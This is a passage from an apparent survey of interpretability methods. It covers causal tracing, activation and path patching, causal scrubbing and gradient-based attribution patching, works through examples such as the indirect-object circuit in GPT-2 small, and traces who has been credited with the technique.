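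Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If the model gives that answer a probability of only 3% on the corrupted prompt, restoring a harmful component can lower it by at most 3 percentage points. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda missed head 10 of layer 11 in GPT-2 small when they used probabilities, but found it when they used the logit difference.

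Finally, they compared restoring the MLPs in a window of neighbouring layers all at once against restoring each MLP alone and adding up the effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured probabilities, as in the original study, the peak effect for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects. Part of the gap could come from the way scores are converted into probabilities. But the peak for windows was typically at least 20% higher with the other combinations of measure and corruption too, so layers probably also interact.

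Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a window of layers keeps corrupted information from re-entering between them, or that several layers together do something none can do alone. In either case, a peak at layer 17 with a ten-layer window reflects the effect of the whole window and does not show that layer 17 is special. They recommend replacing tokens where possible, using the logit difference, and starting with single layers.

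### Whether the pattern holds in newer models

Researchers have found the early site in many models since 2022. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found it in LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, and two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. GPT-2 can't have read a whole name until its last token, which might explain why that token matters so much. In a diffusion model, every token can draw on the whole name, yet the last one still had the strongest early effects. These effects were weaker and more spread out than in the matching conventional models, and editing at the subject's first token also worked well.

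Park and Jo used noise, probabilities and windows of layers, so Zhang and Nanda's concerns also apply to their traces. In Park and Jo's editing tests, the best layers to edit partly overlapped with the traced site, which agrees in one respect with Hase and colleagues' findings.

Models that also process images can lack the early site. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used gradients to estimate the effects of patching and found both sites in every text-only model tested. In LLaVA-style models, which add image input to an existing language model, only the late site was active.

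The role of the MLPs is less consistent. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced facts in 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In the Qwen-based models, restoring attention in the first layers had unusually strong effects at the subject's last token, and they concluded that these models keep many facts in attention. Their severing experiment is evidence against this conclusion. For each model, they selected the layers where effects were most concentrated and severed either attention or the MLPs there. The table shows how much this reduced the indirect effect.

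| Model | MLPs severed (%) | Attention severed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70 | 31 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84 | 0 |

Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention's role because information can take other routes. When they instead set the attention contributions of five consecutive layers to zero, the Qwen-based models produced far fewer words related to the subject. But this could also happen if the MLPs store the facts, because attention has to combine "Space", "Need" and "le" before an MLP can recognise the name. Meng and colleagues gave a similar explanation for strong early attention effects in GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX, which have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL for combining the parts of a name. Park and Jo's results for a larger Qwen model also fit this reading, since the MLPs had the main effect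 and early attention a secondary one.

When an MLP layer matters, its effect may come from several parts of the layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) restored such layers after adding noise to the subject. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert accounted for about half the recovery at the chosen layer. In Mixtral-8x7B, the expert they selected did worse than the layer's other active expert, and only the two together stood out. They restored activations only at the end of the prompt, so their results don't apply to the subject's last token.

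Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) challenge localised storage most directly in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. Instead of adding noise, they used a second subject of the same type and length, such as Bill Gates for the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They passed Merkel's representation through only a few chosen layers and gave the skipped layers activations from the run about Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers for this fact. They repeatedly skipped as many layers as possible, looking for a set from which none could be removed.

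Across 2,000 facts per model, LLaMA 3.1 8B needed an average of 5.9 steps and Qwen3 8B needed 8.0, counting the initial embedding as a step. Subject processing could usually stop early, on average around layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. This is consistent with the early site, but one MLP alone cannot store and retrieve a fact that needs several layers. The study tested whole layers, so it does not show how much the MLPs contribute. The "non-contiguous" in its title describes Qwen better than LLaMA, since 78.6% of Qwen's paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1% of LLaMA's.

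When Hochman and colleagues allowed the search to continue into later layers, they found a different sufficient set for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. They suggest this explains the mismatch between tracing and editing, because an edit can succeed at any step the subject's representation has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there. They do not know whether the models use the later routes in normal runs or only when an intervention blocks the earlier ones.

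## Activation patching and path patching

Causal tracing restores clean activations in a run corrupted with noise. It is a special case of activation patching, which can also use ordinary prompts for both runs and copy activations in either direction. Path patching patches only chosen connections between components, so researchers can work out which components pass information to which.

### The general procedure

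The clean prompt is one on which the model shows the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt changes a detail that the behaviour depends on. In indirect object identification, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which calls for "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose one prompt as the base input and the other as the source input.
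2. Run the model on the source input and store its activations.
3. Run the model on the base input and record the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John".
4. Run the base input again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one and let the later layers compute as usual.
5. Record how much the logit difference has changed.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every component of interest, such as each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads.

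Raw changes are hard to compare between prompts, so researchers often normalise them. If the corrupted prompt is the base, the score that Zhang and Nanda use is

score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted),

where LD is the logit difference. Suppose it is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the corrupted one and −1.4 after a patch. The score is 2.1/7 = 0.3, so this component alone recovers 30% of the difference. A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a negative score means that it pushed the model further towards the wrong name.

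### Restoring and damaging

Inserting clean activations into a corrupted run is called denoising, and inserting corrupted activations into a clean run is called noising, even when neither prompt contains noise. The two can give opposite results. Suppose a component has two inputs, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so noising one input changes its output but denoising one does not. An OR gate needs only one input to be 1, so denoising one input changes its output but noising one does not.

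| Gate | Output, clean | Output, corrupted | One input restored in the corrupted run | One input damaged in the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 (no effect) | 0 (output lost) |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 (output recovered) | 1 (no effect) |

A component is necessary when everything else is intact if damaging it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient when everything else is corrupted if restoring it brings the behaviour back. A zero effect in either direction does not show that the component is irrelevant, because both inputs matter in both the AND and OR gates. The difference between the two effects is the interaction that Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured, which here is +1 for AND and −1 for OR.

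Sufficiency can also be easy to misread. An activation late in the network includes contributions from earlier components, so restoring it restores those contributions too. Full recovery therefore doesn't mean that the behaviour depends on the patched component alone.

When each prompt has its own right answer, a single patch can count as either noising or denoising. Inserting an activation from "The keys to the cabinet" into the run on "The key to the cabinet" weakens the preference for "is" and restores the preference for "are". This is why Yao and colleagues could call the result of such a swap "sufficiency", even though the model had answered the prompt correctly before the swap.

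### Patching one route at a time

A patched component affects everything that later reads its output, directly or through other components. A small network with residual connections makes the problem concrete. It takes a number x and computes

a = x + f₀(x)

y = a + f₁(a).

Let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(a) = a², with x = 1 in the base input and x = 3 in the source input. In the base run, f₀ outputs 2, so a = 1 + 2 = 3 and y = 3 + 9 = 12. In the source run, f₀ outputs 6. Activation patching replaces the 2 in the base run with this 6, which makes a = 1 + 6 = 7 and y = 7 + 49 = 56, an increase of 44.

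The output of f₀ reaches y both directly and through f₁. If only f₁ receives the new value, y = 3 + 49 = 52, an increase of 40. If only the direct route carries it, y = 7 + 9 = 16, an increase of 4. Most of the effect of f₀ therefore passes through f₁, which activation patching alone would not have shown.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate such routes in GPT-2 small. They describe it as a generalisation of Vig and colleagues' mediation analysis. To measure the effect of a sender head on a receiver, they run the model four times:

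1. They run it on the source input and store the activations.
2. They do the same for the base input.
3. They run the base input again with the sender's activation from the source run, while holding every other head at its base value. They record what the receiver would now get as its input.
4. They run the base input a last time, insert only the recorded input at the receiver, and let everything after it compute as usual.

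The third run blocks all routes through other heads. It does not hold the MLPs constant, so an effect the researchers call direct may still pass through an MLP.

### Tracing a circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit, or part of the network, responsible for indirect object identification. They built prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Each source input used the same template with three unrelated names, so it had no repeated name and no single right answer. Patching activations from these inputs into a clean run therefore damages it.

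Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was 49%, since the model also gave some probability to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model and task, probably because it counts those other words as errors.

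The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. They first patched the path from each head at the last word to the final logits. Damaging heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer) sharply reduced the logit difference. These heads attend mainly to the correct name and copy whatever name they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers. Damaging heads 10.7 and 11.10 had the opposite effect, because they lower the score of the name they attend to.

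Tracing the circuit further back requires looking at how an attention head works. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query from the current word with a key from each available word, and it uses those weights to combine vectors from those words, called values. By patching routes into the name movers' queries, the researchers found four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Patching routes into those four heads' values then led them to heads that detect the repetition. The whole circuit has 26 heads.

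| Type of head | Number | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record at each word which word came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second mention of a name to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition by attending to the word after the first mention |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the result to the last word and steer name movers away from the repeated name |
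| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the main name movers are disabled |

The backup heads are a real example of the OR gate. Disabling all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads changed their behaviour, which compensated for the loss. The researchers suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but did not test this.

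Ordinary activation patching would have missed much of the circuit. Zhang and Nanda patched each head's whole output and counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Using the logit difference as their measure, they found three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. Every head they found was in the circuit.

### What the S-inhibition heads carry

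Path patching showed where the S-inhibition heads send information, but not what the information is. It could be the repeated name's identity ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the second name"). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues returned to ordinary activation patching, replacing the outputs of all four heads with outputs from prompts in which one or both signals had changed. The table gives the resulting logit difference.

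| Name in the source input | Same position | Opposite position |
|---|---|---|
| Same repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name repeated | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position is enough to make the model prefer the wrong name, while reversing the identity only halves its preference for the right one. The researchers summarised the results as

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99n,

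where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the opposite one, and n is 1, 0 or −1 for the same, a random or the other name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, close to the measured −3.16. The heads thus carry both signals, and position has more than twice the weight. This experiment comes close to an interchange test, because its source inputs change one hypothesised variable at a time.

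### How well the circuit explains the behaviour

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways, all of which involved disabling heads by setting them to their average activation on prompts with three different names.

Faithfulness measures how well the circuit does the task without the other heads. With those heads disabled, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance. This score cannot show that the circuit is complete, because a smaller circuit without the negative, backup and less clear-cut heads came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1.

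The completeness test therefore removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then checks whether the two still behave alike. If the circuit lacks a backup that the model has, removing the main component will hurt the circuit much more than the model. The two behaved similarly when the researchers removed random heads or all heads of one type. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore missing something that the model can use, at least when certain heads are disabled.

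Minimality is the criterion that every head in the circuit contributes. For each head, the researchers found a situation in which removing it changed performance by at least 1% of the original logit difference. This threshold is low, and they chose the situation separately for each head.

They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model answers with the name that occurs only once, repeating that name should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The researchers admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. The circuit also does not fully explain them, because the S-inhibition heads attend to the extra mention of Mary in a way not seen with the original prompts.

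### Path-specific effects

The idea of measuring an effect along chosen routes is older than path patching. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, asked when experiments on people could determine such an effect. In their example, patients take AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all directly affect survival, but headaches do not.

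Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it, but every other effect of AZT remained. Pneumonia must then affect survival as it would with AZT, but affect the use of antibiotics as it would without AZT. No patient can have both values of pneumonia at once, and Avin and colleagues proved that even controlled experiments can't answer this question in general. The problem arises whenever a variable that the treatment affects has one open route to the outcome and one blocked route. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

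Neural networks don't have this limitation, since a researcher can send different values of the same activation to different places. In the small network above, f₁ received the 6 while the direct route kept the 2.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. They write the network so that each route has its own copy of the input. The small network has four routes, so its output becomes

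y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

Setting x₃ to 3 and the other copies to 1 gives 52, the result of patching only the route from f₀ to f₁. They show that the general procedure is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

This turns a claim about a circuit into a test. The researcher lists the routes that matter, feeds all other routes a different input, and checks how much the output changes. Averaged over many inputs, the size of this change is the "average unexplained effect". The score is

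proportion explained = 1 − unexplained effect / effect when no route is assumed to matter.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test a popular account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. These heads help continue repeated text. For example, after "Nathan" has appeared once, they help complete a later "N" with "athan". In this account, a first-layer head marks each token with the one before it, and a second-layer head attends to the token whose mark matches the current token and copies it.

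The researchers allowed only the routes that this account needs. Compared with ignoring the induction heads altogether, the account explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's prediction error. Adding routes on which first-layer heads process a token's own information raised the figure to 48.6%. The textbook mechanism was therefore much too simple to explain the heads' behavior on ordinary text, even in a model with only 16 heads.

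### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, where both path-patching studies originated, also developed a test for hypotheses about what activations represent. In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a hypothesis consists of a simple algorithm and a match between its steps and parts of the network. The test replaces, in a single run, every activation that should be replaceable if the hypothesis is correct, and checks whether the model performs as well as before.

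In one example, a network receives three numbers and must decide whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that activation A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, activation B represents the same for the second, and the third number does not matter. Suppose the base input is (5, 6, 7). The first number in (8, 0, 4) is also greater than 3, so replacing A in the base run with its value from (8, 0, 4) should not change the output.

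The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards:

1. For each part of the network that the hypothesis includes, choose a random input that gives the matching step of the algorithm the same value as before.
2. Repeat this for the parts that feed into it, so that A's own inputs may come from yet another example.
3. Take all activations that the hypothesis leaves out from random inputs.
4. Run the network with these replacements and record its performance. Average over many runs and compare with the original network.

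An interchange test does the opposite and copies a variable from an input where its value differs. With (5, 0, 7) as the base input and (1, 0, 7) as the source input, copying A should change the answer from "yes" to "no". Causal scrubbing would never make this swap. It would copy A from (8, 0, 4), where A has the same value as in the base input, and the answer should remain "yes". The interchange test can therefore show that changing a variable has the predicted effect, while causal scrubbing shows that the differences the hypothesis ignores do not affect performance.

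Redwood Research prefers to replace a component's activation with one from a random input rather than with zeros or an average. When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, but later layers may still rely on its usual range of values. An activation from a random input removes the information and preserves that range.

Passing the test does not prove a hypothesis, because vague hypotheses pass easily. For example, the hypothesis that the output depends on everything in the input allows no replacements, so it always passes. Redwood Research suggests starting with broad claims and making them more specific while watching performance. Comparing average performance can also hide errors, because replacements that help on some inputs and hurt on others may leave the average unchanged. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore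 normally average the absolute change on each input.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Patching every component separately requires a lot more computation as models and prompts get larger. Testing 144 heads at each word of a 15-word prompt takes 2,160 runs. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects at once. Let L(n) be the output measure when a component has activation n, with everything before it as in the base run. The exact effect of a patch is

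L(n_source) − L(n_base).

Near n_base, a smooth function is approximately a straight line whose slope is the gradient:

L(n_source) ≈ L(n_base) + (n_source − n_base) · ∂L/∂n.

Subtracting L(n_base) gives the estimate

effect ≈ (n_source − n_base) · ∂L/∂n,

with the gradient taken at n_base. A single backward pass, the calculation that models use in training, gives the gradients for every activation in the network. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass are therefore enough for all components, although nobody has actually inserted anything.

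The estimate is exact if L is linear, but it can be very wrong if L is curved. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways the estimate misses important components.

The first is saturation. Suppose a head divides its attention between two words, and the first word's score is 6 higher than the second's. The first word then receives 99.75% of the attention. If the source input reduces the difference in scores to 0, the first word's share falls to 50%, a drop of about 50 percentage points. But the softmax curve is almost flat at a difference of 6, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 1.5 points. Components that determine where a head attends can therefore seem to have almost no effect.

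The second is cancellation. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4.8 through later layers, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 4%, the estimated total is 0.008, and the neuron drops far down the ranking.

AtP\*, the improved version, addresses each problem separately. For queries and keys, it calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. This takes less compute than two extra runs. To reduce cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time ignoring the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. If the effects along two routes cancel out, leaving out one route lets the other's effect show up in the estimate.

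Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any method that did not use gradients, and AtP\* missed fewer of them. But cancellation does not explain every miss. Of the three neurons whose rankings improved most, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, but the third had no direct effect.

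They recommend using the estimates to choose candidates, then patching those candidates to measure their actual effects. This removes false positives but cannot recover components that the estimates missed. To limit that risk, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate an upper limit on the size of any missed effect. They are less confident about using gradients for whole layers, where patches make larger changes and the linear approximation is less accurate.

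### Automating the search for circuits

In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated part of the search with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with all the connections between a model's components and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it inserts the value from a corrupted prompt. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, it removes the connection for good. The connections that remain are the proposed circuit.

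ACDC removes parts of a working model, so it can miss redundant components. Removing one input of an OR gate changes nothing, and ACDC discards it. The other input then becomes essential, so ACDC keeps it and reports only half of the mechanism. The search order determines which half.

The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes two faster successors. Edge attribution patching, by Aaquib Syed and colleagues, uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection. Michael Hanna and colleagues added integrated gradients, which use the slope at several points between the two runs instead of only one, and obtained circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour more faithfully. Neither method shows what the components in the circuit do. Wang and colleagues needed attention patterns and further experiments to determine that.

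### Which methods are the same

The table compares the five main methods in their usual forms.

| Method | What researchers insert | Where it comes from | What they measure | Hypothesis they test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation analysis | A neuron's activation or a head's attention weights | A prompt with one word changed | Proportional change in a ratio of two probabilities | Part of the word's effect passes through this component |
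| Interchange intervention | A vector at one location | Any other input | Whether the output matches the algorithm's | This location stores a particular variable |
| Causal tracing | The vector after a layer, or the contributions of several layers | The same prompt without noise | Rise in the right answer's probability | Restoring this activation helps to recover the fact |
| Activation patching | Any activation | A clean or corrupted partner prompt | Change in logit difference | This component matters to what differs between the prompts |
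| Path patching | A component's output, along chosen connections only | A partner prompt | Change in logit difference | The component matters through this route |

The first four methods all copy an activation from one run into another. If Vig and colleagues had reported a logit difference for their "nurse" and "man" prompts, their indirect effects would have been indistinguishable from activation patching results. Interchange interventions differ because the researcher predicts the exact output beforehand, and causal tracing differs because its base input is not a real sentence.

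Path patching differs from activation patching because later components receive different values of the same activation. The two give the same result only if the chosen connections include every route from the component to the output.

Some related methods differ from activation patching and path patching. Ablation and amnesic probing change activations but don't copy them from a second run. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch without performing it. Distributed alignment search copies only part of an activation vector. Causal scrubbing copies activations from other runs, but selects them so that the output should stay the same.

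Geiger et al. (2025) use causal abstraction as a common language to describe all five methods, along with causal scrubbing, concept erasure, sparse autoencoders and steering, which changes activations to control a model's behaviour. The common language makes the methods easier to compare, but it covers many different operations.

### Patching in larger models

In a preliminary test on the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affected the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. Larger models may therefore use a more complicated mechanism even for this simple task. GPT-2 small remains a common test case, partly because researchers can check new findings against the known circuit. This is one reason *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* used the task in 2026.

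Other studies from 2025 and 2026, such as Lu et al., Choe et al. and Gidi et al., apply patching to much larger open models to answer a narrower question. They locate where one kind of information matters and compare that location between models or languages, without trying to describe every step from input to output.

The compute needed for patching depends on the choice of unit. Ordinary patching is practical for whole layers and short prompts, even in a large model. For single neurons or connections, researchers usually estimate effects with gradients, then run exact patches on the most promising candidates. Features from sparse autoencoders are more numerous than neurons, but most are zero for any given token. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders in which only 10 to 20 features are active for a layer of 500 neurons, so there are far fewer activations to patch.

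## Who has been credited with the technique

Researchers who copy activations between runs trace the technique to Vig, Geiger, Meng, or the statisticians who developed mediation analysis. They differ partly because some credit the copying itself, while others credit the causal theory that explains what it measures, its use for testing a proposed algorithm, or the names and software that spread it. Most of these papers first appeared as preprints with dated versions, and some changed a good deal between versions, including in their citations.

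### Swaps before 2020

The oldest close match comes from research on images. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, studied networks that turn random numbers into pictures. Each layer of such a network holds many channels, which are grids of activations. The researchers wanted to find groups of channels that control separate aspects of a picture, and they tested a group with a procedure called hybridization:

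1. Generate two pictures from independent random inputs and store the activations of one layer from both runs.
2. Take the chosen group's activations from the second run and the rest of the layer's activations from the first.
3. Let the remaining layers turn the mixture into a picture.

This is the same operation as activation patching, with the first picture as the base and the second as the source. The researchers measured a group's influence on each pixel as

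influence = average of |Y(base with the source's group) − Y(base)|,

where Y is the pixel's value and the average covers many random pairs. The absolute value is necessary because the pairs have no direction. If a swap from one picture to another makes a pixel 3 units brighter, the opposite swap may make it 3 units darker, and the two would cancel. Vig and colleagues could keep the sign because their prompts always changed in the same direction, away from the stereotype.

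Besserve and colleagues also addressed the concern that a swap may put the network into a state it never normally reaches. They call a group modular if its values can occur together with every combination of values in the rest of the layer. Suppose a group and the rest of its layer can each be 0 or 1, but only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) normally occur. The group is not modular, so a swap can produce a pair that never normally occurs, such as (1, 0).

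The description of hybridization comes from a revised version of the paper. The researchers posted the first version in December 2018, which is the earliest possible date for the procedure but not a confirmed one.

Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, came closer to testing an algorithm. They trained a small recurrent network on SCAN, a task in which commands become sequences of actions. "Jump opposite left", for example, becomes "turn left, turn left, jump". They approximated the network's encoding of a command by a sum with one term for each word:

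encoding ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

Each f is a vector for a word, and each r is a vector for the word's role, which mostly reflects its position. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b fit the result to the network's encoding. To turn "opposite" into "around", the researchers subtracted the term for "opposite" and added one for "around" in the same role. They then checked whether the network produced exactly the right actions for "jump around left". This "constituent surgery" worked about 90% of the time for one replacement and about 60% for eight in a row.

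The researchers predicted the exact output, as in an interchange intervention, but they computed the inserted vector from a fitted formula instead of taking it from a second run. In the first version of the paper, from October 2019, they operated on the approximation of the encoding, while in a later version they describe altering the network's own encoding. They present the surgery as an extension of the analogies that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found among word vectors in 2013, where adding and subtracting vectors leads from one word to a related one.

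### Two papers in April 2020

Vig and colleagues posted their study of gender bias in late April 2020. The first version defines the natural direct and indirect effects for neurons and attention heads and gives the total effects for GPT-2. They credit the theory to Robins and Greenland and to Pearl, and describe mediation analysis as unexplored for interpreting deep language models. The one precedent they name for using it on machine learning models is Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie's 2019 work, which applied it to simpler models but measured only total and controlled direct effects.

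Vig and colleagues could have arrived at the copying operation without knowing about hybridization, because they chose to measure Pearl's natural indirect effect. This effect requires the value the mediator would have under a different input, and the obvious way to get that value from a neural network is to run that input and copy the activation.

Within days of Vig's paper, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) released *Modular Representation Underlies Systematic Generalization in Neural Natural Language Inference Models*, the first version of their paper on BERT and negation, which was later published under a different title. This version already replaced a vector in one run of BERT with a vector from another. It did not cite the papers by Vig, Besserve or Soulos, or any other study that changed a network's activations. Since the two papers appeared so close together, the two groups probably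 found the operation independently.

Vig's group started from statistics, while Geiger and colleagues started from an argument that the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made in 1988. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that human thought is systematic: anyone who understands "the puppy loves Sandy" also understands "Sandy loves the puppy", because the mind can recombine known parts. Soulos and colleagues cite the same argument, including its requirement that the parts of a representation have causal effects of their own. This common background could explain why Geiger's and Soulos's groups both replaced one part of a representation and predicted the result, even if neither knew of the other's experiments.

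### How the test of an algorithm developed

The April version of Geiger's paper did not yet compare BERT with a separate algorithm. With the negated sentences about trees and elms as the base input and the pair about pugs and dogs as the source input, the researchers did two things:

1. They replaced the words in the base input with "pugs" and "dogs" and ran BERT normally.
2. They ran BERT on the original base input but inserted the vector from the source run.

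If both gave the same answer, the two examples "interchanged" at that location. The prediction came from BERT itself, so if BERT misjudged the negated sentences about pugs and dogs, a successful swap had to reproduce the mistake. Under the later test, the swap has to give the answer that the INFER algorithm computes, even if BERT would give a different answer with the new words.

The two tests agree whenever BERT answers the reworded input correctly, which it usually did after fine-tuning. Both the first and published versions contain the same four consistent sets of examples, so the main experiment was probably complete by April. The interpretation changed more. In April, the researchers called the sets "conclusive evidence" of modular representations. In the published version, in November, they claimed that BERT partially embeds a particular algorithm, and they changed the title to match.

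In a revision between these two versions, still under the old title, Geiger and colleagues call the method an "interchange intervention" and present it as their central contribution. They also cite Vig's study and the LSTM experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, and write that their work "builds on these previous efforts". They therefore knew of Vig's study by then, but the method didn't necessarily come from it, because the swaps were already in the version that lacked the citation.

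Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues released *When Bert Forgets How To POS*, the first version of their paper on amnesic probing, in June 2020. They cite Vig and colleagues mainly to explain how their own method differs. They write that earlier researchers intervened on inputs or on "specific parameters", whereas amnesic probing changes a representation and avoids querying millions of parameters. "Parameters" is misleading here because it normally means a network's weights, and Vig's group had changed activations. Elazar and colleagues do not discuss Geiger's paper, and they name Feder and colleagues' CausaLM as concurrent work.

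| Date | Study | What the researchers inserted or removed | Earlier work they name |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 or later | Besserve and colleagues | Groups of channels from another picture | Pearl's counterfactuals and David Bau's interventions on image generators |
| October 2019 | Soulos and colleagues | A word's vector from a fitted formula | Pearl and Mikolov's word analogies |
| Late April 2020 | Vig and colleagues | Neuron activations and attention weights from another prompt | Robins and Greenland, Pearl, Zhao and Hastie |
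| A few days later | Geiger and colleagues, first version | BERT vectors from another example | No earlier interventions on activations |
| June 2020 | Elazar and colleagues | A property, by projection | Vig, as a contrast |
| By November 2020 | Geiger and colleagues, revised version | BERT vectors from another example | Giulianelli and Vig |

### The names

The term "interchange intervention" can be traced fairly clearly to Geiger's 2020 revision, although the April version already used "interchange" and "causal interchange". Meng and colleagues introduced "causal tracing" in February 2022 for their experiments with noise, and Wang and colleagues introduced "path patching" in November 2022. The last two terms may have been used earlier in other fields, but their present meaning in language model research comes from the 2022 papers.

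The first use of the term "activation patching" cannot be established. By late 2022 it was common in the blog posts, tutorials and code of researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Such informal writing often leaves no dated record of who used a term first. Nanda did much to spread the term through his glossary and TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting and changing a model's activations, but this does not show that he coined it.

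Researchers no longer use these names consistently. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) uses "interchange intervention" for replacing an activation at each layer in turn to find the parts of a network most responsible for logical reasoning. Many other researchers would call this activation patching. The paper notes that it uses separate terms for interventions that can be special cases of one another.

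*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) combines the two vocabularies in the term "interchange patching". The researchers divided inputs into frequency bands and swapped whole vectors between bands at the position where the model makes its prediction. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output matched the source's target at least 94% of the time. They report this as interchange intervention accuracy, but their hypothesis is much simpler than INFER because it states only that the answer follows the vector. This has to be true after the last layer, where the model computes its prediction from that vector alone. Swaps in layers 0 to 2 never made the output follow the source, which is a more informative result.

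### Whom later researchers cite

Citations for the technique follow no consistent rule.

| Study or material | Name of the method | Whom the researchers credit |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues (2022) | Causal tracing | Pearl and Vig |
| Wang and colleagues (2022) | Path patching | Vig |
| Nanda's TransformerLens tutorials (2022) | Activation patching | Meng |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2023) | Path patching | Pearl, for path-specific effects |
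| Zhang and Nanda (2023) | Activation patching | Vig |

Nanda credited the technique to two different groups within a year. In his tutorials, he introduced activation patching as a technique from Meng and colleagues' study of factual recall. In the abstract of their 2023 paper, he and Fred Zhang treat activation patching, causal tracing and interchange intervention as names for one technique and cite Vig and colleagues for it. The later attribution is better supported, since Meng's group had named Vig's study as a source.

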